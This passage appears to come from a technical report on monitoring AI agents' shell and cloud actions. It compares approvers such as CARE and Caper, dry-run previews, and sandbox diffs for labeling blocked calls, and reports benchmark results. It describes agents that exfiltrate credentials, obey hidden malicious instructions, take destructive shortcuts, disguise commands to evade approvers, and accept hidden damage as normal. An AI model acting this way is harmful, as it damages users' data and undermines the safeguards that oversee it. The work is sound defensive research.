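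CoLiS did this for a small part of the shell language. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) reports that the CoLiS interpreter passed only 8 of 161 tests of shell behavior, mostly because it lacked common features. That is good enough for finding bugs in a large collection of scripts, where the tool only misses the bugs in scripts it can't handle. But a blocked call that the tool can't handle gets no computed label, which lowers coverage.

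In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether shell users could have the kind of analysis before execution that most other production languages already offer. SaSh, which several of the same researchers developed, handles much more of the shell than CoLiS. It uses a handwritten specification for each external command, such as "afterwards, these paths are deleted" for `rm`. SaSh found 115 of the 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts, and it raised no false alarms about those bugs in the corrected versions. ShellCheck, a popular checker that looks for suspicious patterns in the text, found 42. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects.

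SaSh gets these results partly by being optimistic. It mostly assumes that commands succeed, goes through most loops only three times by default, and treats any command it has no specification for as having no effect. This reduces false alarms, but SaSh therefore doesn't produce a may list. If a script calls an unfamiliar program, a clean report doesn't establish an upper limit on what the script could delete. Someone who wants that limit would have to assume instead that an unknown command can change anything its permissions allow.

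The one bug that SaSh missed was in a Debian setup script. With a certain option, the script prints a list of packages and then deletes the folder that the user named. Lazarek and colleagues could have set SaSh to report this, but users often want the folder they name to be deleted. Static analysis could therefore compute the direct effect, but not whether the user intended it.

### CARE's score of 0.345

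CARE (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an approver for agents' shell commands, also works from a command's text and some information about its paths. It produces a risk score instead of a list of effects.

CARE first undoes common disguises. For example, it recognizes `rm -rf /var/log/*` even if the agent has stored the pieces in variables and put them together at the last moment. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. One depends on the type of command, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for wiping a disk. Another depends on the locations involved, so that writing to a system folder scores 0.70 and reading from it only 0.10. The third reflects matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and the fourth reflects risky structure, such as passing downloaded text straight to a program that executes it. The total is

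score = 0.3 × type + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough and otherwise queries a language model.

One of the paper's worked examples is `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a project's build folder to another machine. The command scores 0.40 for its type, copying over a network, and 0.75 for matching a pattern for transfers between machines. The other two scores are zero, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just short of an automatic block. The language model classified the command as safe, and the command ran and copied 42 files.

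The direct effect of that command is a set of new and overwritten files in `/data/`. An engineer could work out that set from listings of the two folders, but not from the score of 0.345. Liu and colleagues call the score "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability", and it doesn't rank their own examples by harm. A command that plants a script to run whenever the shell closes, which their data labels as dangerous, scores only 0.18. Adding up the scores of blocked commands therefore wouldn't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

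CARE and a may analysis differ most clearly on unfamiliar programs. CARE gives a command that isn't in its word list 0.35 for type. If nothing else about the command looks suspicious, its total is 0.105 and CARE allows it. This is reasonable for an approver, since an agent that couldn't run any unfamiliar program would be of little use. In the paper's main test, CARE caught 76% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.9% of safe ones. But a may analysis has to assume the worst about the same program, and if nobody can read its code, the computed label should be "unknown".

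## Built-in dry runs: what each kind of preview reports and leaves out

Static analysis can't bound the effect of a program whose code nobody can read, but the program may have its own preview. In CARE's example, adding `--dry-run` to the rsync copy command makes it compare the two folders and list the files it would transfer, without transferring any. The same code produces the list and does the copying, so the engineer doesn't need a separate model of rsync's rules. In the terms used earlier, rsync supplies f and looks up s itself.

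Developers use "dry run" for several kinds of check, so a successful one may reveal little about what the real action would do. Some check only that a request is well formed, and some only that the sender has permission. Others compare the request with the system's current state and list the differences. The most thorough carry out the request and cancel it before the result becomes permanent.

### Form and permission

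Kubernetes runs software across many machines, and its command-line tool, kubectl, has two kinds of dry run. According to the Kubernetes reference, the "client" kind prints the object that kubectl would send, without sending it. The blog post *How to valid your K8S manifest file* (2021) tries this on a file that gives a web server the port number -1. The dry run reports the server as "created (dry run)", but the real command fails because port numbers run from 1 to 65535. A label computed from that preview would record a new web server, when the true direct effect was an error message.

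*Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, describes a DryRun parameter for EC2, which rents out virtual machines. If a request to terminate a machine includes this parameter, AWS only checks whether the sender has permission and does not terminate the machine. It returns `DryRunOperation` if the sender has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not.

For a blocked action, a refusal from the dry run is more useful than `DryRunOperation`. If the agent had no permission to terminate the machine, D is empty, and without the safeguard the agent would only have received an error message. `DryRunOperation` leaves D almost entirely unknown, because the reply is the same for an idle test machine and for the one that runs the company's database. The termination might also have failed for another reason, such as a setting that protects the machine.

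The engineer has to send the request with the agent's credentials, since an administrator's would test the wrong permissions. The engineer should also send it soon, because people often tighten an agent's permissions after an incident, and a later dry run would test the new ones.

A dry run in AWS's key-management service checks the request's parameters as well as permissions. AWS's *Testing your permissions* lists 15 operations that support dry runs, including encrypting and signing. Scheduling a key for deletion isn't on the list, although losing a key can make everything encrypted with it unreadable. A dry run returns an error whether or not the real call would have succeeded, and only the error's name distinguishes the two cases. A script that treated every error as a failed call would label every blocked call harmless.

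AWS is still adding checks of this kind. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun* (2026) reports that Kinesis, AWS's data-streaming service, gained one on September 1, 2026. This check also tests only whether a request would succeed.

### Valid files that fail to deploy

Many agents that manage cloud systems write infrastructure as code, which means files describing the servers, networks and storage that a tool should create. Such a file can pass every check of its form and still fail when the cloud provider tries to build what it describes.

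Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often files that pass automated checks still fail to deploy. They gave six language models 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. They used one program to check each resulting file's formatting and another to check it against the rules of AWS's template language, then tried to deploy it in a real AWS test account. Of the files that passed both checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

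The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the researchers saw the same problem in templates they had collected from AWS's samples and public code repositories to build the benchmark. Of the 465 templates that passed the rule checker, 265 (57%) failed to deploy.

Neither rate applies directly to blocked calls. The test account started empty, and many templates assume that something already exists, such as a network or a login key. The models' most common error, at 14.7% of the total, was leaving a parameter without a value, often for one of these items. Some of the same templates would have worked in a company's own account with the values filled in.

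Still, the results are a good reason not to label a blocked deployment "would have created these resources" just because the file is valid. A failed deployment can also create resources. Zhang and colleagues point out that Terraform, a popular tool for infrastructure files, has no built-in rollback, so a deployment that fails halfway can leave some of its resources in place. Those resources can cost money or expose data, just as they could after a successful deployment.

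### Comparing the request with the current state

Terraform's own preview goes much further than a check of the file. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, from the company that develops Terraform, describes how it works:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the objects it already manages.
2. It compares them with the configuration.
3. It lists the changes that would make them match.

If a safeguard blocks an agent's `terraform apply`, a plan can provide a computed label such as "3 to add, 1 to change, 12 to destroy", with the name of each object. With one option, `terraform plan` returns different exit codes for no changes, changes and an error, so a script can pick out the blocked calls that would have changed nothing.

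*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a plan catches. The researchers ran the reference solutions of a Terraform benchmark, which its developers had supplied as correct answers. Of these, 89% passed `terraform init`, which prepares the folder and fetches the necessary plugins, but only 59% completed a plan, so about a third of the files that passed the first step failed the second. These figures don't measure how often a file that completes a plan later fails in deployment, and the researchers' own version of the benchmark replaced AWS with an emulator.

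A Terraform plan can also contain unknown values, which are marked "(known after apply)". HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* gives the example of an object that refers to the ID of another object that hasn't been created yet. Unknown values can make the plan overstate what will change. Spacelift's *Terraform plan shows changes that are not applied* describes a plan that lists "4 to change" before a run that changes only one, because Terraform couldn't determine in advance whether the unknown values would differ from the old ones.

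In that respect a plan resembles a may list, but it also leaves out some effects. A configuration can include provisioners, which are scripts that run as part of setting up a server. HashiCorp advises trying every alternative before using provisioners, since Terraform can't predict what they do. OpenTofu is an open-source offshoot of Terraform, and its *Provisioners* explains that this is because a provisioner can in principle take any action.

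Terraform also previews changes only to resources it manages, as *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper's interviews at a major cloud provider suggest that unmanaged resources are common, because engineers often bypass Terraform during outages and change things directly. Suppose one of them put a server in a subnet that Terraform manages, and a safeguard later blocked an agent's attempt to delete the subnet. The plan would list the subnet but not the server. AWS refuses to delete a subnet that is in use, so the real run would probably have failed at that point, after deleting whatever came earlier.

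Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a similar preview called what-if. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* explains that the preview can wrongly report a property as deleted when the file doesn't mention it and Azure fills it in by default. In one of the article's examples, an edit removes a label and a section from a virtual network. The preview correctly lists both deletions, but it also lists the deletion of a policy setting that neither version of the file mentions, which fits the pattern Microsoft describes as "noise". The preview also reports a change to any property whose value comes from the `reference` function, because it compares the current value with the unevaluated formula.

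The omissions matter more for labeling. If what-if can't work out part of a deployment in advance, it may leave out a whole module (a group of resources that the file brings in together). Recent versions of the command-line tools warn about this, but older ones don't. What-if also stops expanding nested files after 500 of them or after five minutes, and marks the remaining resources "Ignore". It uses the same word for resources that the deployment would leave alone, so a script that reads "Ignore" as "no effect" may be wrong about resources in the files that what-if didn't expand.

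By default, what-if checks the resources and the sender's permissions, but another setting checks only the file's syntax and structure. A label computed from what-if should therefore record the setting and the tool's version.

Ansible, which configures servers by running a list of tasks called a playbook, has a preview called check mode. Each task uses a module, and Ansible's *Validating tasks* explains that modules that don't support check mode "report nothing and do nothing". According to TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes*, these include the modules that run shell commands. If a blocked playbook would have edited a settings file and then deleted a data folder with a shell command, the preview might show only the edit.

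Skipping a task can also distort the preview of later tasks. Ansible's *Check Mode (“Dry Run”)* cautions that the preview is less useful when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a playbook might delete old backups only if a command finds that the disk is nearly full. Check mode skips the command, so the preview can't determine whether the backups would have been deleted.

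More seriously, a playbook's author can exempt a task from check mode by adding `check_mode: no`. Ansible then makes the change for real during the preview, as TechTarget warns. Here the agent writes the playbook, so it controls this setting. An engineer who previews a blocked playbook without reading it could carry out the action that the safeguard stopped.

### Running the request and canceling it

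A "server" dry run in Kubernetes sends the request to the live system, which processes it without saving the result. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the reply is the final object the system would have stored, with defaults filled in and the usual validation done. A request with port number -1 fails this validation. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) specifies that a dry run also fails if it tries to create an object that already exists or update one that doesn't. Some details of a successful reply, such as random names, ID numbers and timestamps, will differ from those of a real run, but they rarely matter for judging harm.

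Many organizations connect Kubernetes to admission webhooks, separate services that can reject or alter a request before Kubernetes saves it. A preview that left them out could therefore be badly wrong. But some webhooks change other systems when they receive a request. *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that Kubernetes rejects a dry run unless each webhook's configuration states that dry runs have no side effects.

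A user reported this problem in *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a forum thread about software for running the Elasticsearch search engine. The error was that a webhook "does not support dry run". Kubernetes might still have accepted the real request, so the computed label should be "unknown", not "no effect". A preview can also change something if a webhook's author has wrongly declared the webhook free of side effects.

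The server dry run leaves out the most when the action is a deletion. By default, deleting an object in Kubernetes also deletes the objects that depend on it. Suppose an agent tries to delete a Deployment, the object that keeps a service running, and the service has 40 pods. In a real deletion, separate cleanup programs would detect the change and remove the Deployment's dependent objects, including the pods, which would shut down the service. In a dry run, Kubernetes never records the deletion, so the cleanup programs don't act on it and the preview covers only the Deployment. An engineer can find the rest of D by looking up the dependent objects, but has to know to do so.

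Requesting a dry run also carries some risk. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real action, so a program that labels blocked deletions needs permission to delete. The address of the request must end in `dryRun=All`. If the address has `dryRun` without a value, Kubernetes carries out the request.

PostgreSQL has two previews, one weaker than the other. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* describes the weaker one, the EXPLAIN command, which shows how the database plans to carry out a query. The plan includes an estimated row count, which should ideally approximate the number of rows the query would return, update or delete, according to begriffs open source's *using-explain.txt*, a copy of the same chapter. PostgreSQL bases the estimate on table statistics, which can be out of date.

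In the stale-accounts example, EXPLAIN might estimate 38,000 customers when the true number is 41,200. That would be close enough to tell a large deletion from a small one. But the plan covers only the customers table, so it omits the 128,000 orders that the cascade rule would also delete.

The stronger method is to start a transaction, run the command and cancel everything:

1. `BEGIN` opens the transaction.
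2. The engineer counts the orders and runs the DELETE, which reports how many customers it removed.
3. The engineer counts the orders again.
4. `ROLLBACK` restores the rows.

The two counts of orders are necessary because PostgreSQL's report for a DELETE doesn't include rows that a cascade removes from other tables. The difference between the counts is exact, apart from orders that customers place in the meantime. This method also runs any triggers, applies the database's rules and reveals errors, so it recovers much more of D than any other preview described here.

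Running the deletion and then rolling it back is also the most intrusive kind of preview. The deletion takes 40 seconds, and if logging in updates a customer's row, customers whose rows it has marked for deletion can't log in until the rollback. Trying out `DROP TABLE` this way would stop everyone from using the table. The rollback also doesn't restore the sequence numbers that the trial uses. Worst of all, the shop's trigger would pass 41,200 addresses to the mailing service. If it does so immediately, tens of thousands of customers will read that the shop has closed their accounts when it hasn't. Running the trial on a separate copy of the database, with the mailing service disconnected, avoids both the locks and the messages.

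Some commands can't be previewed this way. `DROP DATABASE`, one of the most destructive commands, can't run inside a transaction in PostgreSQL. And if the agent's script contains its own `COMMIT`, the deletion becomes permanent before the engineer's `ROLLBACK` runs. As with Ansible, someone has to read the blocked text before previewing it.

`EXPLAIN` and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` are easy to confuse. Plain `EXPLAIN` doesn't execute the statement, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does, as Crunchy Data's copy of the manual warns. The manual advises putting `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`.

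### What a tool's description can establish

Many of the tools that agents use have no preview. Those that follow the Model Context Protocol may instead have annotations, short statements by the developer about what the tool does. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite things as well as add them. Two others indicate whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether the tool deals with outside systems. The protocol's specification treats all four as hints and advises against relying on them when they come from an untrusted server.

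Even an accurate annotation is weaker evidence than a preview, because it describes the tool rather than the specific call. A developer writes it once, without knowing what arguments an agent will supply or what the system will contain. A file-deletion tool has the same annotation whether the call would remove the only copy of a customer database, an empty folder, or nothing because of a typo in the path, whereas a preview can show which of these would happen.

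By default, the protocol treats a tool as possibly destructive if its developer leaves out the annotations. That is prudent for an approver, but an operator who counted every blocked call to a "destructive" tool as prevented harm would include calls to unannotated search tools.

A trustworthy `readOnlyHint` is probably the most useful annotation for labeling, because it implies that the blocked call would have changed nothing. The call could still have led to harm. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords without changing it, then send the passwords somewhere in its next step.

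The table starts with declarations and ends with trial runs.

| Tool | Check performed | Label for a blocked action | Known omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol annotations | None; the developer's description | Type of effect the tool may have | Arguments, current state, size of the effect |
| kubectl, client dry run | Builds the request locally | Object the agent tried to create or change | The server's validation and webhooks |
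| EC2 DryRun | Sender's permission | "No effect" if refused | Everything the call would do if permitted |
| PostgreSQL EXPLAIN | Plans the query from table statistics | Rough number of rows | Cascades and triggers |
| Ansible check mode | Compares each supported task with the server | Changes by supported modules | Shell commands and steps that depend on them |
| Azure what-if | Compares the file with current resources | List of changes, some of them false | Modules it can't work out; files beyond its limits |
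| Terraform plan | Compares the configuration with managed resources | Objects to add, change or destroy | Provisioners, unmanaged resources, values known only after apply |
| kubectl, server dry run | Every stage except saving | Final object, or the error | Dependent objects that cleanup programs would delete |
| PostgreSQL BEGIN, run, ROLLBACK | Runs the command, then cancels it | Exact row counts, if the engineer also counts cascades | Commands that can't run in a transaction; what outside systems do with triggered messages |

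## Running the blocked action in a copy and reading the diff

A trial of the shop's DELETE in an isolated copy of the database avoids the locks and unwanted messages that a trial on the live one would cause. Running a call in a copy also works for programs that have no preview and whose code nobody can read, so it recovers more of D than any other method. It has four steps:

1. Save the state of the system just before the call.
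2. Run the call in a copy that is cut off from the live system and the outside world.
3. Record what changed.
4. Keep the result or discard it.

For a blocked action, the engineer always discards the changed copy in the last step. The record of what changed becomes the computed label.

### Copies that share unchanged data

Copying a whole disk before every call would be slow and take up a lot of space. Copy-on-write storage avoids this by letting the copy and the original share the same data. When something writes to either one, the system copies only the affected piece. A copy of a 500 GB disk therefore takes up almost no space at first and grows only as the two versions diverge.

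An overlay filesystem, a standard part of Linux, puts an empty writable layer on top of a read-only one and presents the two as a single set of folders. If a program edits a file, the filesystem copies it to the upper layer and changes it there. If a program deletes `src/`, the filesystem hides the folder with a marker in the upper layer and leaves its files intact below. To undo all the changes, the engineer discards the upper layer.

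The upper layer is almost a diff, but it needs some interpretation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a program renames a file, an overlay copies the file to the upper layer and leaves a deletion marker at the old location. A script that counted deletion markers would record a harmless rename as a loss. An upper layer also combines the changes of every command that has used it, so each call that needs a label should have its own layer.

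*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "inverse overlay" for a shell that turns plain-language requests into code. The overlay applies changes to the real files and saves the old versions in a separate layer. Other programs can use the new files at once, and the user can undo a command much later if there is enough disk space to keep the old versions. Undoing a change gets harder once other work depends on it. If a user installs one package and then a second that needs it, undoing only the first installation leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state.

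Only the ordinary overlay works for a blocked call, because an inverse overlay would make the change on the live system. But an inverse overlay could supply diffs for calls a safeguard allowed, since it keeps the old version of every file they changed.

### Memory, and state outside the copy

Files are only part of a system's state. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods. A copy containing only the files would have no processes to kill, so the diff would be nearly empty.

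*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that saves files and running processes together. It saves files by freezing the overlay filesystem's current writable layer and adding a new one on top. It saves a process by creating a frozen duplicate that shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. Most of the data stays shared, because an average step by a coding agent changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds on average, and restoring took 1.86 milliseconds.

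DeltaBox can't restore anything outside the sandbox. If an agent writes to a remote database, the rows stay there after a rollback. Even inside the sandbox, DeltaBox doesn't save the operating system's kernel or files outside the agent's task folder. If a blocked command would have edited a settings file elsewhere on the machine, a rollback would not restore that file, and a diff of the task folder would not show the edit.

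*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to some remote services by recording how to reverse each change. For a database, it saves the original rows so that a later command can restore them. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it can't be used to label a blocked call, because the call would have to run on the live service first.

### One command through Caper

Wu and colleagues, who gave the `make clean` example, built a system called Caper that runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it. In one of their recorded cases, the agent proposed `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. The script came with the project, and its name suggests that it checks the project's dependencies. Caper handled it as follows:

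1. **Snapshot.** The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and Caper turns off the container's network access. Caper saves the container's files before the command runs.
2. **Traced execution.** Caper runs the command while a tracing tool logs what its processes ask the operating system to do, such as opening a file or a connection. The agent doesn't see the command's output yet.
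3. **Effects report.** Caper compares the files before and after, and picks out the important events from the trace. Here it reduced a 165 KB trace to a 3.4 KB report. The script had read `.env`, a file that typically holds passwords and keys, printed 165 bytes, and tried to reach three network addresses. Every connection failed, and no files changed.
4. **Decision.** A language model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It blocked this command because reading credentials and contacting outside addresses goes beyond a dependency check.
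5. **Commit or restore.** If the model allows a command, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output, so the command doesn't have to run again. After this block, Caper removed the container, started a new one from the snapshot and gave the agent the reason.

The file diff for this command is empty, so a label based on the diff alone would be "no effect". Only the trace contains the read and the attempted connections. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in which agents misused files. Writing to files accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. A file diff could reveal the damage in about five-sixths of these cases but would miss the leaks. People chose to publish these reports, so the proportions among blocked calls may be quite different.

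Even with the trace, part of the external effect is missing. Caper links a connection to the files that the same process read beforehand, which doesn't prove that the process would have sent their contents. Because the connections failed, the script never sent anything. Wu and colleagues suggest routing traffic to a recording proxy, a stand-in server that saves each request and answers with placeholder data. An engineer could then read the outgoing message, though not the real server's reply.

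A report can also have enough detail to decide whether to block a call but too little to label it. In another case, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also dropped three database tables. The effects report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The model correctly suspected data loss and blocked the command. But the file shrank because the migration had also compacted the database, and many databases keep a file at its old size after dropping a table. To label a call like this, an engineer should open both versions of the database and compare their tables.

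### Harmful tools and their safe twins

One of the two benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 716 tasks, each with a realistic software project and a request that could lead to harm. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. In 275 of them, the project or a tool's output contains hidden malicious instructions. In 174, a reasonable request could lead the agent to choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database instead of changing part of it. In the other 233, the request itself is dangerous for reasons the agent can find in the project's files.

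SABER's own scoring shows how hard it is to label actions from their text. SABER counts a run as harmful if a command matches a dangerous pattern, if the effects it infers from the commands break a safety rule, or if a language model judges the run harmful. Wu and colleagues found mistakes in the inferred effects. For example, SABER had counted a search for the word "scp" as running `scp`, a program that copies files to other machines. They corrected the rules and rescored every system.

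Wu and colleagues' other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, avoids this problem because they know what each command does. They started with 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues' tests. In each, the user asks the agent to do a routine job by running a tool, such as deploying the project with `./tool`. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues packaged the harmful code in four ways: a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a chain of scripts, and a compiled program without its source code. This produced 102 dangerous tasks.

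Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and other files, but its tool does only the requested job. Wu and colleagues ran all 204 tools to check that the dangerous ones did the damage and the twins did none. An approver that blocks a twin has therefore certainly made a mistake. Y(1), the outcome if the call runs, is known in advance for these calls, though it is unknown for almost all other blocked calls.

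They compared Caper with six other systems. Three of these, TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, are guard models, which classify the text of requests and commands as safe or unsafe. The others are Claude Code's auto mode; CARE, which scores commands mainly by rules; and YoloFS, which lets the agent undo its own changes. The same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the agent in every row.

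| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

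Under SABER's original scoring, Caper's harm rate was 9.0% and the lowest rate among the other six was 16.0%, so Caper's lead doesn't depend on the corrections.

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of the twins (one of 102). The approvers that judged text hardly distinguished between the two groups because, as with `make clean`, the text was the same in both. TS-Guard blocked the command in 8.8% of each group, auto mode in 3.9% and CARE in 2.0%.

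Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, for both auto mode's classifier and Caper's approver, so auto mode's results don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. They also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, which is a fairer comparison because the agent and its surrounding software stayed the same. With Caper in place, 10.0% of the SABER tasks ended in harm instead of 14.8%, and the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks did so 6.9% of the time instead of 62.7%.

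### Observed and predicted effects

Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict what a command would do without anyone running it, by changing only the evidence that Caper's approver received. The model, gpt-5.6-luna, read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and predicted the command's effects.

| Evidence, besides the conversation and the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
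|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Judged by harm alone, prediction looks at least as good as observation. The difference in harm, four tasks against eight, could easily be due to chance because each system ran each task only once. The difference in blocked twins, 63 against one, is too large to be due to chance.

This is partly because the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver then blocked every compiled twin. But the approver also blocked 46.2% of the twins whose tool was a script, even though the predicting model could read all the code. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and it tends to block when uncertain.

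That tendency is tolerable in an approver, since a mistaken block usually wastes only some time, but it is a serious problem for labels because each mistake adds a harm that would never have happened. Suppose a safeguard has blocked 1,000 calls, of which 100 would have been harmful, and both methods correctly identify those 100. If their error rates on the other 900 matched those for the twins, labeling by predicted effects would count 656 calls as harmful, and labeling by observed effects would count 109. The first count would make the safeguard look more than six times as useful as it was. Real blocked calls aren't like the twins, so the actual error could be much smaller, but nobody could tell from the predictions alone.

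Predictions can also be circular. If a language model blocked a call because it predicted harm, and a similar model later makes the same prediction from the same text, their agreement adds little evidence because both could have made the same mistake. A diff from running the call in a copy doesn't depend on either model's prediction.

Researchers had earlier used predicted effects for a different purpose, testing agents. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces an agent's tools with a language model. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes a plausible result, and the agent continues as if the tool had run. This makes it practical to test an agent with many tools, because nobody has to build or connect them. It is a reasonable way to find out whether an agent would attempt something risky. But as Wu and colleagues point out, an emulated effect is what the model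 predicts the call will do, which may not be what the code does. If a deployment tool secretly deletes a source file, an emulator given no sign of this will describe a normal deployment.

The content of an observed record matters too. When Wu and colleagues removed the before-and-after text of changed files from Caper's report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Harmful outcomes rose from three to ten in the tasks where the tool overwrote a file and fell from five to four where it deleted one. A list of files is enough to show a deletion, but without the text, an overwrite shows up only as a change in file size.

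An approver can still judge badly from a good record. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it the observed effects reduced the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. An operator who wants labels should therefore save the record as well as the verdict, so that a better judge can review the record later.

### When the agent or an error code decides

Some systems record the effects of a command but let the agent decide whether to undo them. YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the changes and can return to an earlier state.

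Zhong and colleagues tried this with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, the agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three cases.

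The results were worse in Wu and colleagues' larger test, which used a different model as the agent. The agent went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those still ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it never went back, 33 ended in harm. Together these make up the 36 harmful outcomes (35.3%) in the table. Harm was measured in the files as the agent left them for the user to review, so a careful user might have prevented some of the losses. On SABER, the harm rate was slightly higher with YoloFS than with no approval, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Undoing file changes also can't take back a password the agent has already sent.

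YoloFS's list of changes would be a useful source for a computed label, but the agent's decision about those changes would not, because an agent that proposed a command may not recognize the damage afterward. Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of the public reports that recorded the agent's reaction described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) relies on a simpler signal, whether a command returns an error. It blocks known destructive commands and copies the project folder before running any other command that might change it. It restores the copy only if the command returns an error. In Yan's tests, it rolled back all 20 failures, but harmful commands often run without an error. For example, a tool that deploys a project and also deletes a source file returns no error, so the system would keep the deletion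 and discard the copy that could have reversed it.

An error doesn't mean that nothing happened, either. A Terraform deployment, for example, can fail halfway. A labeling program would be wrong to treat success as harmless or an error as "no effect".

### Using approval records as outcome labels

Wu and colleagues built Caper to decide approvals and didn't test whether its records accurately label the outcomes of blocked actions. The idea that the records could be used this way is an inference from their results.

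This method will probably work for shell commands. By the time Caper blocks a command, the command has already run in the container and its effects have been recorded. To check the benchmark's labels, Wu and colleagues gave two language models each tool's code and a complete list of the file changes. The models judged every dangerous tool unsafe and every twin safe, three times each, for 1,224 correct answers.

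The harm in YoloFS-Ext is unusually clear, since a file disappears or loses its contents without anyone asking for it. The approver's verdict would be a poor label in less obvious cases. The effects report would be a better one, but Caper shortens it for the approver, with a target of 4 KB and a maximum of 8 KB, so a long list of changed files may be reduced to a summary. A system built for labeling should save the full diff.

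Caper also covers only shell commands. Direct file edits need it less, because the call already contains the new text. Calls to remote services are a bigger gap, since the operator usually can't copy the service.

An operator could keep an existing approver and still get these records by taking a snapshot whenever the approver blocks a call, then running the call in a copy afterward. The agent could continue in the meantime. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also runs each command in a copy-on-write layer and traces it, but uses formal rules instead of a language model to decide whether to keep the result.

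### Time and storage

Caper's snapshot takes about a third of a second. Overall, the sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, mostly because Caper has to replace the container afterward. The approver typically takes another 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the effects report. The language model cost rises from $0.017 to $0.019 per SABER task.

By these figures, labeling only the blocked calls takes little time. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls with 50 blocked, running every call in Caper's sandbox would add about 550 seconds, while running only the 50 blocked ones would take about 75. But the benchmark's commands are short, with a median running time under a tenth of a second. A half-hour build would take at least that long in a copy.

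Overhead varies widely with the copying method. The systems in this table ran on different machines with different projects, so only the large differences are meaningful. E2B is an existing sandbox service that Dong and colleagues hosted and measured themselves.

| System | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| Caper | Container's files | 0.35 s | 0.97 s |
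| DeltaBox | Task's files and processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Yan's system copies the whole project folder instead of sharing unchanged data. For a 250 MB project, this increased the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but those times imply 39%.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which creates a copy-on-write branch in under 350 microseconds, however large the filesystem is. But reading and writing files through BranchFS can be slow. When Zhong and colleagues used it for a software build that normally takes 20 seconds, it added more than two minutes.

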